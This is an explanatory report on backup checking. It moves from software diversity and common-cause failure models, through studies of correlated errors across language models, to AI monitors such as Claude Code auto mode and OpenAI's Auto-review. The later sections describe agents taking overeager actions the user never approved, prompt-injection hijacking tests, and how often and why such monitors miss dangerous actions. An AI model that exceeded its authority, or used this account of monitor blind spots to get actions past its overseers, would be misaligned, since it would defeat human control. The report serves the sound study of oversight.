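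Bishop and colleagues also restate Littlewood and Miller's result that if one system has the same chance of failing on every case, the two systems fail independently, whatever the other system does. For example, suppose a clerk perfectly checks a random tenth of all payments. The clerk's misses don't depend on how confusing an invoice is, so they are independent of the primary's errors, but the clerk still misses 90% of those errors. The company needs a backup with a low conditional miss rate, which independence doesn't guarantee.

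There is little evidence that real systems can have a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for the launch programs and found it positive, according to Littlewood and colleagues. It was negative in another, rather contrived experiment in which researchers had planted the errors. Bishop describes a more natural case from a European project on reactor software. A certain function always gave a 1 when it failed in one program, and the matching function always gave a 0 when it failed in another, so at least one of the two was always right. A backup that blocks every payment it finds confusing would benefit in the same way, because its confusion could never let a bad payment through, but it would block more good ones.

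Littlewood and colleagues point out that a second program built by a very different but less reliable method may fail so often that the pair does worse than two programs built by the better method. Without figures for both effects, a manager can't tell whether the benefit of using a different method outweighs the harm from its lower reliability.

### Common-cause failures in nuclear and process plants

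Engineers who work with pumps and sensors have the same problem and usually take a more direct approach. They put a number on the share of failures that hit both components at once. This share is β, and the method is the beta-factor model. If each component fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If p is one in 1,000 and β is 10%, the first term is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million, so nearly all the risk comes from common causes. Making both components ten times more reliable would therefore make the pair only about ten times more reliable, rather than the hundred times expected if their failures were independent.

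For rare failures, β is roughly the chance that the second component is down when the first one fails, so it plays the same role as a conditional miss rate. This is why the example gives the same answer as the one with 1% hard cases. But β only summarizes how often failures coincide, while the difficulty model explains why. A single β can also cover causes unrelated to difficulty, such as a sensor that both systems read.

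The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, includes this model. Its formula multiplies β by the probability that a component has an undetected dangerous fault, which depends on how often engineers test the component. A worked example in *10B SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a presentation on the standard, sets β at 10% for pressure transmitters and 1–2% for the analogue inputs of the control logic.

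The basic beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every component in a group, so a third pump appears to add almost no protection. According to Ma's *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants rely mainly on the more detailed alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, which have separate parameters for two components failing, three failing and so on. The US regulator's current handbook, the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), covers all three models.

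The official US figures come from a national database of failures. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) used records from 2006 to 2020 to make separate estimates for many kinds of pump, valve, breaker and generator. Some of these estimates rest on very little data. In the first version, the figures for one kind of emergency feedwater pump, driven by a steam turbine, included plants that have only one such pump and so cannot have a joint failure. Correcting this left only five plants. Those five had recorded no common-cause failures in 15 years and at most one ordinary failure, so the published estimates are little more than the generic values that the calculation started from.

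Borrowing a β from other equipment would be risky for the invoice backup. If the company used the 10% figure for pressure transmitters as the backup's conditional miss rate, it would install the backup even if each false block cost $20. At that cost, the backup would be a net loss because its real conditional miss rate is 40%. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta factor model to software in digital control systems, where the analyst first has to identify what the programs have in common.

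### How much diversity still helps

The 27 programs in the launch experiment also showed a large benefit from diverse software. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while a group of three with a majority vote failed on about 40, an improvement of nearly 18 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on only about one case in a million, but most engineers would still be very pleased with the gain. Many people, particularly in the United States, took the experiment as a reason not to use diverse software at all, a conclusion that Littlewood and colleagues think overlooks this benefit.

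The improvement from voting varies widely in other experiments. For NASA's 20 programs, Knight and Leveson list failure rates that imply a 30-fold improvement, while Bishop cites a statistically unbiased estimate of only four-fold. In a later flight-control experiment, the developers controlled changes to the specification more strictly and tested much more heavily. After the first round of acceptance tests, groups of three were about 13 times more reliable than single programs. This gives the UCLA critics some support, since the better process seemed to reduce the number of common faults. But by the end of the second round, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults, which left little for voting to correct.

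These are averages, and some groups of three launch programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Most of these experiments also measured voting rather than backups. The closest to a backup was a 1985 project, described by Littlewood and colleagues, that used professional programmers. One program did the work, a test checked its output, and a second program took over if the test failed. This prevented about 70% of the failures the first program would have had alone, which suggests that the invoice backup's 60% is plausible.

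Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, which people often cite as proof that diversity works in practice, provide only weak evidence of it, according to a 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues. On these aircraft, one flight computer does the work while another with different software monitors it. If they disagree by more than a set amount, the pair shuts down and another pair takes over. The reviewers knew of no catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in any safety-critical system of this kind. The computers had sometimes disagreed, but a disagreement might come from a brief hardware glitch or a small difference between two correct programs, as well as from a software fault that the design had caught. Nobody knows how the same aircraft would have performed with a single program built with equal care. The regulators who certified the aircraft treated the diversity as an extra reason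 for confidence and did not rely on it.

Boeing also considered diverse software for its 777 and decided against it. Keeping the versions separate would have meant restricting how much its software engineers could talk to its system engineers, and those conversations are one of the best ways to find wrong requirements. Two programs that follow the same wrong requirement will fail together, even if their code is very different.

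## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A company can easily buy its backup AI from a different vendor than its primary, or at least give it a different prompt. Researchers have tested in two ways whether such differences make the models fail on different cases. Some have had AI models write programs from the same specification and compared where the programs fail. Others have asked many models the same questions and compared their wrong answers. The invoice backup judges payments, so the results on questions are closer to its job. But the program studies show failures in much more detail, because researchers can run a program a million times.

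### Coding agents in place of students

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment using AI. They gave the original launch specification to five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Across the five agents, they tested 23 models. Each model had to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others produced no usable program.

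Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random cases. Of the 48, 27 never failed, including every one from Codex. But in 429 cases, two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 cases expected if the programs had failed independently.

The published totals match exactly if 18 of the 48 programs all fail on the same 419 cases, two others fail together on another ten, and no other failures coincide. Sixteen of the 18 fail on nothing else, so their failure records are identical, even though agents from several vendors wrote them in three languages. If a company used one of the 18 as its primary and picked a backup at random from the other 47 programs, it would have a 36% chance of picking one that also fails on all 419 cases and a 64% chance of picking one that fails on none of them.

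Most of the programs that failed made the same mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be much bigger. For example, suppose two points are 2 units apart and a third lies 0.1 units off the midpoint between them. A circle of radius 1 contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of about 5. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 2. Because the mistake is in the method, using a different programming language doesn't prevent it.

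Voting reduced the number of failures. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, while a group of three with a majority vote failed on 131. But one very bad program failed on 10,469 cases, more than all the others put together. Without it, the average for a single program is much lower:

(48 × 387.44 − 10,469) / 47 ≈ 173

If the 18 programs share their failures as described, groups of three drawn from the remaining 47 programs would fail on about 123 cases on average. Voting would remove only 29% of failures, rather than the 66% that the published averages suggest, because most of its benefit came from outvoting one program.

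The bad program also makes the others look more independent than they are, because it fails so often that many joint failures would happen by chance. Without it, the expected number of joint failures drops from 115 to about 31, but the actual number is still 429. That is 14 times as many as expected, compared with ten times for the students' programs.

In Ron and colleagues' test, a program picked at random had a 56% chance of never failing, and a random group of three had a 68% chance. This is fairly modest support for their claim that the results are the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

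### How much of the possible gain voting delivers

One specification with one tempting mistake may not be typical. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, chosen for their moderate difficulty. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages with three kinds of prompt: a plain request, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

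They measured the benefit of voting by its redundancy effectiveness, which is the share of the reliability gain expected under independence that a group of programs actually delivers:

redundancy effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single)

Here reliability means the chance of passing every test for a problem. R_single is the average reliability of the group's members, R_vote is the reliability of their majority vote, and R_independent is what the vote's reliability would be if each program kept its own failure rate but failed independently of the others. A value of 1 means voting achieves the full gain that independent failures would give, 0 means it achieves none of it, and a negative value means the vote is less reliable than the average member.

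For groups of five programs, reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91. If the programs had failed independently, it would have risen to roughly 0.95, so the redundancy effectiveness was 0.44. For groups of three, the effectiveness was 0.43. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, it was only 0.27 for groups of three and 0.24 for groups of five.

The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. Nogueira and colleagues measured how many standard deviations the number of shared failures was above the number expected by chance. The average was 2.0 on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases. Part of this increase is because there were about twice as many edge-case tests, and the score grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same. But the share of program pairs with a statistically significant overlap also rose,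 from 66% to 72%. This makes a backup less useful, since a primary's dangerous errors may well be concentrated in unusual cases.

Failures that look different can also have the same cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs made the same mistake: they relied on the overall size of a grid and ignored how its values were arranged. A company that compared only the failure patterns would overestimate how differently the programs worked.

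The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97 when their programs voted together, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. So a company choosing between the two arrangements would do better to use GPT-OSS alone. GPT-4.1 mini may still be useful as a backup, because its errors have different effects in that role. In a vote, two programs from the weaker model can outvote a correct program from the stronger one, whereas a backup that wrongly blocks a payment only sends it to a clerk.

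### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes on questions, covering more than 350 models. Its best-known result comes from 71 models that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

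The 60% is not a conditional miss rate, because it leaves out the cases where the primary is wrong and the backup is right. Suppose a backup works out its own answer and blocks the primary whenever they differ. Then

conditional miss rate = P(backup is wrong, given that the primary is wrong) × P(same answer, given that both are wrong)

A backup can answer the same question as the primary and block it whenever their answers differ. If the backup is also wrong on half of the primary's mistakes, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the primary's mistakes. It would also block the primary whenever the primary was right and the backup was wrong. An invoice backup that only answers "allow" or "block" can't catch mistakes by giving a different wrong answer, so with the same error rate it would miss half of them.

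Kim and colleagues also looked at what makes two models agree on wrong answers. In the set of 71 models, coming from the same company raised the rate of agreement by about 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 13. In the set of 349, a shared company raised it by nearly 7 points, a shared architecture by nearly 8, and the same increase in accuracy by 5.

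Models from different companies can still be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

The cost of shared mistakes is clearest when models judge together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then used a standard formula to convert the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

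effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and a correlation of φ = 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges at that correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Many of these sentences are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But the panel was also worth only two votes on a separate task, picking the better of two responses.

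### Why a judge favours models like itself

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether a model is a worse judge of models that make mistakes similar to its own. They created a measure of similarity, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), that doesn't count two models as alike simply because both are usually right. They calculated it in three steps.

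1. Find the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the results, and then average over all the questions. If both models are always certain, this is just the share of questions on which they give the same answer.
2. Find the agreement expected by chance. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has n options, the chance agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1). The first part covers questions that both get right, and the second covers matching wrong answers.
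3. Calculate CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and a CAPA of 1 means that they always agree. Suppose two models are always certain and each gets 80 out of 100 four-option questions right. Their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If the models have ten of their 20 missed questions in common, both are right on 70. If they also give the same wrong answer on six of those ten, their observed agreement is 0.76 and their CAPA is about 0.31.

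Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models, without giving the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble a capable judge. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

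In one example, Qwen2.5-72B judged that Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, was right 71% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller model was right only 41% of the time. If its written answers were about as accurate, the judge must have accepted at least half of the wrong ones. The judge gave a lower score, 67%, to a Llama model that was better than the smaller Qwen model.

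Avoiding models related to the primary is therefore sensible, but it doesn't remove the problem, since a judge also favours unrelated models that make the same mistakes it does. Kim and colleagues likewise found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer too.

### A misleading correlation in forecasting

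A study of forecasts seems to show even stronger dependence between models from different vendors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three were effectively a single source with some noise.

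But this measure produces high correlations almost automatically, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and pick unrelated random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half of the outcomes are yes, the variance is 0.25 for the outcomes and 0.04 for the forecasts. The correlation between their errors is then 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, which is higher than Spiro's figure.

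The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared weakness. All three models overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. A company that used one of them to check another's forecasts would probably not correct this bias.

### Whether stronger models fail more alike

If better models make increasingly similar mistakes, backups will catch a smaller share of errors as AI improves. Goel and colleagues found evidence of this growing similarity in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Average CAPA, their measure of how similar models' mistakes are, rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that better models make more similar mistakes.

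Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where their stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. The pair with the least overlap, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a redundancy effectiveness of 0.59 in groups of three. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also found that the two best models in its test, Claude and Gemini, made nearly unrelated errors on 62 tasks (a correlation of 0.12), while the weaker models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90.

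Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Models that are weak at programming share simple mistakes, such as using a method that is too slow. On one contest problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time, and the strongest models wrote none. On a multiple-choice test, a good model avoids the obviously wrong options, so its remaining errors tend to be on questions with one very tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

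The measures differ too. Kim and colleagues count how often two models' wrong answers match, while Nogueira and colleagues count how often two programs fail the same test, whatever their wrong outputs are. An incorrect answer key could make good models appear to share errors, because they would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. This does not seem to explain most shared errors, at least for small models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models to estimate quantities and, using robust measures, found correlations of about 0.65 between their errors. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

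Both trends could be real. Better models make fewer errors, so two of them fail together less often, but a larger share of their remaining errors may be ones that other good models also make. A backup's conditional miss rate depends on that share. For tasks that involve judgement, the evidence that the share rises is stronger, because it comes from hundreds of models, while Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve and left out the largest. But most of those hundreds are now old, and nearly all the questions were multiple choice.

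There is less evidence on recent models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 17 of the 330 maths problems (5.2%), all 67 gave a wrong answer. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, this would be expected on only 2.3% of problems. Adding a second or third backup may therefore help less than the pairwise figures suggest. However, 17 problems is a small number, and errors in the answer key could also make every model appear wrong.

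*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models, including Claude Opus 5.5 from late 2026, understand what a teammate is thinking. Three copies of a Claude model were all wrong together between 5 and 19 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, partly because some cases were hard for every model. Copies of Opus 5.5 failed together about 1.7 times as often as this shared difficulty explained, while copies of the weaker Claude Haiku showed no such excess. Mixing different models removed the excess failures but not those due to shared difficulty. So for the most accurate models, a copy of the primary may be an especially poor backup.

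### What a different vendor, prompt or language buys

The results for code allow a direct comparison of three of these changes. Two other studies compared models from the same family or provider with models from different families or providers. In the table, higher redundancy effectiveness and lower error correlation are better.

| What varies | Measure | Same | Different | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
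| Model | Redundancy effectiveness, groups of three | 0.27 | 0.44 | Nogueira and colleagues |
| Programming language | Redundancy effectiveness, groups of three | 0.37 | 0.44 | Nogueira and colleagues |
| Prompt | Redundancy effectiveness, groups of three | 0.41 | 0.44 | Nogueira and colleagues |
| Provider | Error correlation, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | Chen |
| Model family | Error correlation, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | Gorbett and colleagues, described below |

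Changing the prompt does the least to reduce shared mistakes. Kohli's panel was worth about two independent votes whichever of three prompts the judges received. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) gave one model different roles and found an error correlation of 0.86 between an "advocate" and a "domain expert". A "skeptic" was more useful because its errors were less correlated with the advocate's, at 0.52. But a company that tells its invoice backup to be sceptical should check how many more valid payments it blocks.

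A different programming language helps somewhat more, but only if the backup is a program. A different model helps most, although the gain is smaller than the fall in correlation suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

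Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term would be the total if the errors were independent, and using checkers from different model families reduces only the second term.

Suppose each checker accepts 20% of false claims. If ρ is 0.36, the value for models of the same family, both checkers accept 9.8% of false claims, so the second misses 49% of the first one's errors, compared with 20% of false claims overall. If ρ is 0.26, the value for different families, the second checker misses 41% of the first one's errors. The company could get the same improvement by staying within the same family and finding a second checker that accepts 15% of false claims instead of 20%.

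The benefit was even less clear in the actual experiment, which used 15 openly available models. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models shared a family and 8.9% when they did not. With another kind, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families seemed slightly worse. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the two models share a family.

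Measured differences between models' responses may be a better guide to whether they share mistakes than their vendors' names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared how well the written responses of 38 models compress together, after removing the effects of length and character frequency. Responses with similar structure compress better together than apart. Models with less similar responses shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, even after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for dissimilar responses gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. This is a small but useful gain from a test that needs no answer key.

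For the invoice company, each 10-point cut in the backup's conditional miss rate saves 1 cent per payment. Suppose its current backup comes from the same family as the primary, and switching to another family lowers the rate from 40% to 32%. If a false block costs $5, the loss falls from 6 cents per payment to 5.2, so the switch is worthwhile if the new backup blocks no more good payments than the old one. If a false block costs $20, the loss falls from 12 cents to 11.2, still more than the 10 cents the company would lose with no backup.

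## How well one AI catches another's harmful actions

Test questions can show whether two models share mistakes, but a backup has to judge what another AI is about to do. The best-documented backup of this kind is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code writes and runs programs on a developer's computer, so a bad action can delete files, leak passwords or break a live service. It originally asked the developer to approve most commands. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model approves or blocks those commands instead, and it has since made auto mode the default.

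### What the backup sees and decides

Anthropic tuned the backup mainly to catch agents that make honest mistakes or do more than the user wanted, according to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One user, for example, told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else, and tried to delete it.

The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without the backup's review, because developers can check and undo such edits later. The backup reviews most other actions, including web requests and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system.

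To judge an action, the backup reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something, or the contents of files and web pages, which might include hostile instructions. When Anthropic added the explanations and contents, the backup became worse at catching overeager actions. When it saw only the agent's actions, it had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

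The backup compares each action with a list of rules. Anthropic makes some of these absolute, such as the rule against sending private data to outsiders. Others don't apply if the user has asked for that exact action. For example, the agent may overwrite a project's shared history if the user directly asks it to, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo".

When the backup blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and a person has to approve the next action. In March, Claude Code ended unattended sessions that reached either limit. Under the current rules, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it withholds the blocked action but lets the agent keep working. If the backup fails to return a verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

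### Trading misses against false blocks

Anthropic tested the backup in March on three sets of actions. The backup wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions (about nine) and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

These rates come from two checks by the same model. In the first, a quick filter, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to block if in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model does a careful check of the same information, reasoning step by step. Auto mode blocks an action only if both checks flag it, so the careful check can remove false blocks but can't catch anything the filter let through.

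The bottom two rows of this table apply the rates for real actions to the invoice example. In that example, the primary AI makes one $1,000 error in 10,000 payments, so without a backup the company loses an average of 10 cents per payment.

| | Quick filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |
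| Loss per payment, false block costs $5 | 43 cents | 3.7 cents |
| Loss per payment, false block costs $20 | $1.71 | 9.7 cents |

The careful check releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the quick filter flags, but also about 11% of the overeager ones. If a false block costs the invoice company $5, the careful check adds about 1 cent per payment in missed errors but saves 40 cents in false blocks. The quick filter alone would be better only if each dangerous error cost more than about $39,000.

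If a false block costs $20, the company barely gains from the backup. The backup must have a miss rate below 20% to save money, and a sample of 52 actions is too small to distinguish 17% from 20%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the backup recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without mentioning that this could involve overwriting shared history. A backup checking invoice payments could make the same mistake. If a manager writes "settle things with this supplier", the backup could notice that the agent is paying the full balance and still take the message as approval, although the manager had agreed only to an instalment.

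### How much the rates depend on the work

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but not which systems the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. The backup missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it reviewed and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. It doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 37% of the actions that changed something. Counting those edits, 81% of the dangerous actions got through.

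Ji and colleagues chose unusually ambiguous requests, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's. But a primary may well make many of its dangerous errors on such requests. Suppose that 1% of the company's invoices are this ambiguous and account for half of the primary's dangerous errors. Suppose also that the backup has Ji and colleagues' error rates for reviewed actions on these invoices and Anthropic's error rates on the rest. It then misses 44% of the dangerous errors overall and wrongly blocks 0.7% of payments. If a false block costs $5, the company loses 7.9 cents per payment, compared with 3.7 cents in the table. If a false block costs $20, it loses 18.7 cents, compared with 9.7 cents. The ambiguous invoices remove most of the backup's benefit in the first case and turn a small gain into a large loss in the second.

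*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, reports fewer misses. The researchers ran an open-source version of auto mode on recorded coding sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the backup. The backup caught 91.6% of 344 harmful sessions and wrongly stopped 9.7% of 1,590 harmless ones. The 9.7% is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because a session contains many actions, each of which could trigger a false block. The false-block rate in *Tether* was 35.3% on one set of tasks and 5.7% on the other. Giving the backup a detailed written policy cut false blocks to 3.5% overall, but it then caught slightly fewer harmful sessions (89.2%).

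Sistla and colleagues' own checker, which applies formal rules to what a command actually does, stopped all 344 harmful sessions and 4.7% of the harmless ones. However, they had refined the rules on sessions from the same benchmarks and left out the kinds of action that the checker couldn't follow. The checker also can't recognise harm that depends on the meaning of a text or program, and recognising such harm is the main reason to use an AI backup.

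### Better information

Making a backup stricter usually reduces misses but increases false blocks, while better information can reduce both. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears temporary files. Each project has its own file defining what the command does, so in one project it deletes only temporary files, while in another it also deletes the source code. A backup that sees only the command can't tell whether it will delete the source code.

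Wu and colleagues therefore built a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the backup what changed. If the backup objects, the system undoes the changes. They tested it on pairs of tasks with the same request and command, where the command did damage in one task and was harmless in the other. When the backup wasn't shown the changes, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks at least once, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. When it was shown them, these figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%.

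They also tested the system inside Claude Code on 682 other tasks. 10.0% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% under ordinary auto mode. Both tests used the same agent and the same backup model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the 14.8% may not hold for auto mode with its usual Claude model. With no backup, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm, but that test used a different program to run the agent.

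Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supports the same conclusion. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the backup more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved backup caught about half of those the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

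For invoices, the equivalent would be to show the backup how each payment would change the supplier's balance.

### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI released a similar backup, Auto-review, for its Codex coding agent in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. The backup reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The backup reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

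According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the backup sees the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, both of which Anthropic chose to hide from its own backup. OpenAI's backup ends the agent's current turn after refusing three actions in a row, or ten in its last 50 reviews.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the backup missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions and 0.7% of synthetic cases in which outside text had hijacked the agent. Auto mode's miss rate was higher, at 17%, but Anthropic measured it on 52 real cases, which may be harder than synthetic ones. OpenAI's backup approved 99.1% of real requests, so it wrongly blocked at most 0.9%. At these rates, and with each false block costing $5, the invoice company would lose between 1 and 5.5 cents per payment, depending on how many refusals were mistaken.

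Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well AI agents resist hijacking by instructions hidden in outside content, with and without a backup AI. The testers made 720 attempts against each agent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0% succeeded without a backup and 5.8% succeeded with OpenAI's backup, Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Against Claude models, 0.09% succeeded without the backup, auto mode, and none succeeded with it. Because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own, the test provides almost no evidence of how well auto mode works as a backup.

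### AI and human reviewers

Auto mode replaced a human backup, so its error rates should be judged partly against people's. Anthropic's August 2026 article describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands.

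| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

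Testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only six (top row), or 5%, of the 116 that auto mode missed. This suggests that people and the AI found some of the same commands hard to recognise as dangerous. Adding a tester's judgement to auto mode's would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and the testers had little at stake because they were not working on their own code. A developer whose company's live database is at risk might read more carefully. Simon Willison, an independent developer, finds it plausible that auto mode beats constant requests for approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still get through and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

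Evidence from real use also suggests that most people approve requests without much thought. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so people may be much better reviewers when they get fewer, more meaningful decisions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agent incidents and found that the way users approved actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the user's files.

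Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with human approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

A backup can look better than it is when compared with tired human reviewers. Suppose a clerk at the invoice company glances at every payment and catches 13.6% of the primary's errors. That saves about 1.4 cents per payment, enough to pay for roughly two seconds of the clerk's time at $25 an hour. Almost any AI backup would improve on the clerk, but it could still miss a large share of the errors. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for users who carefully review every action, and it recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes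 changes themselves.

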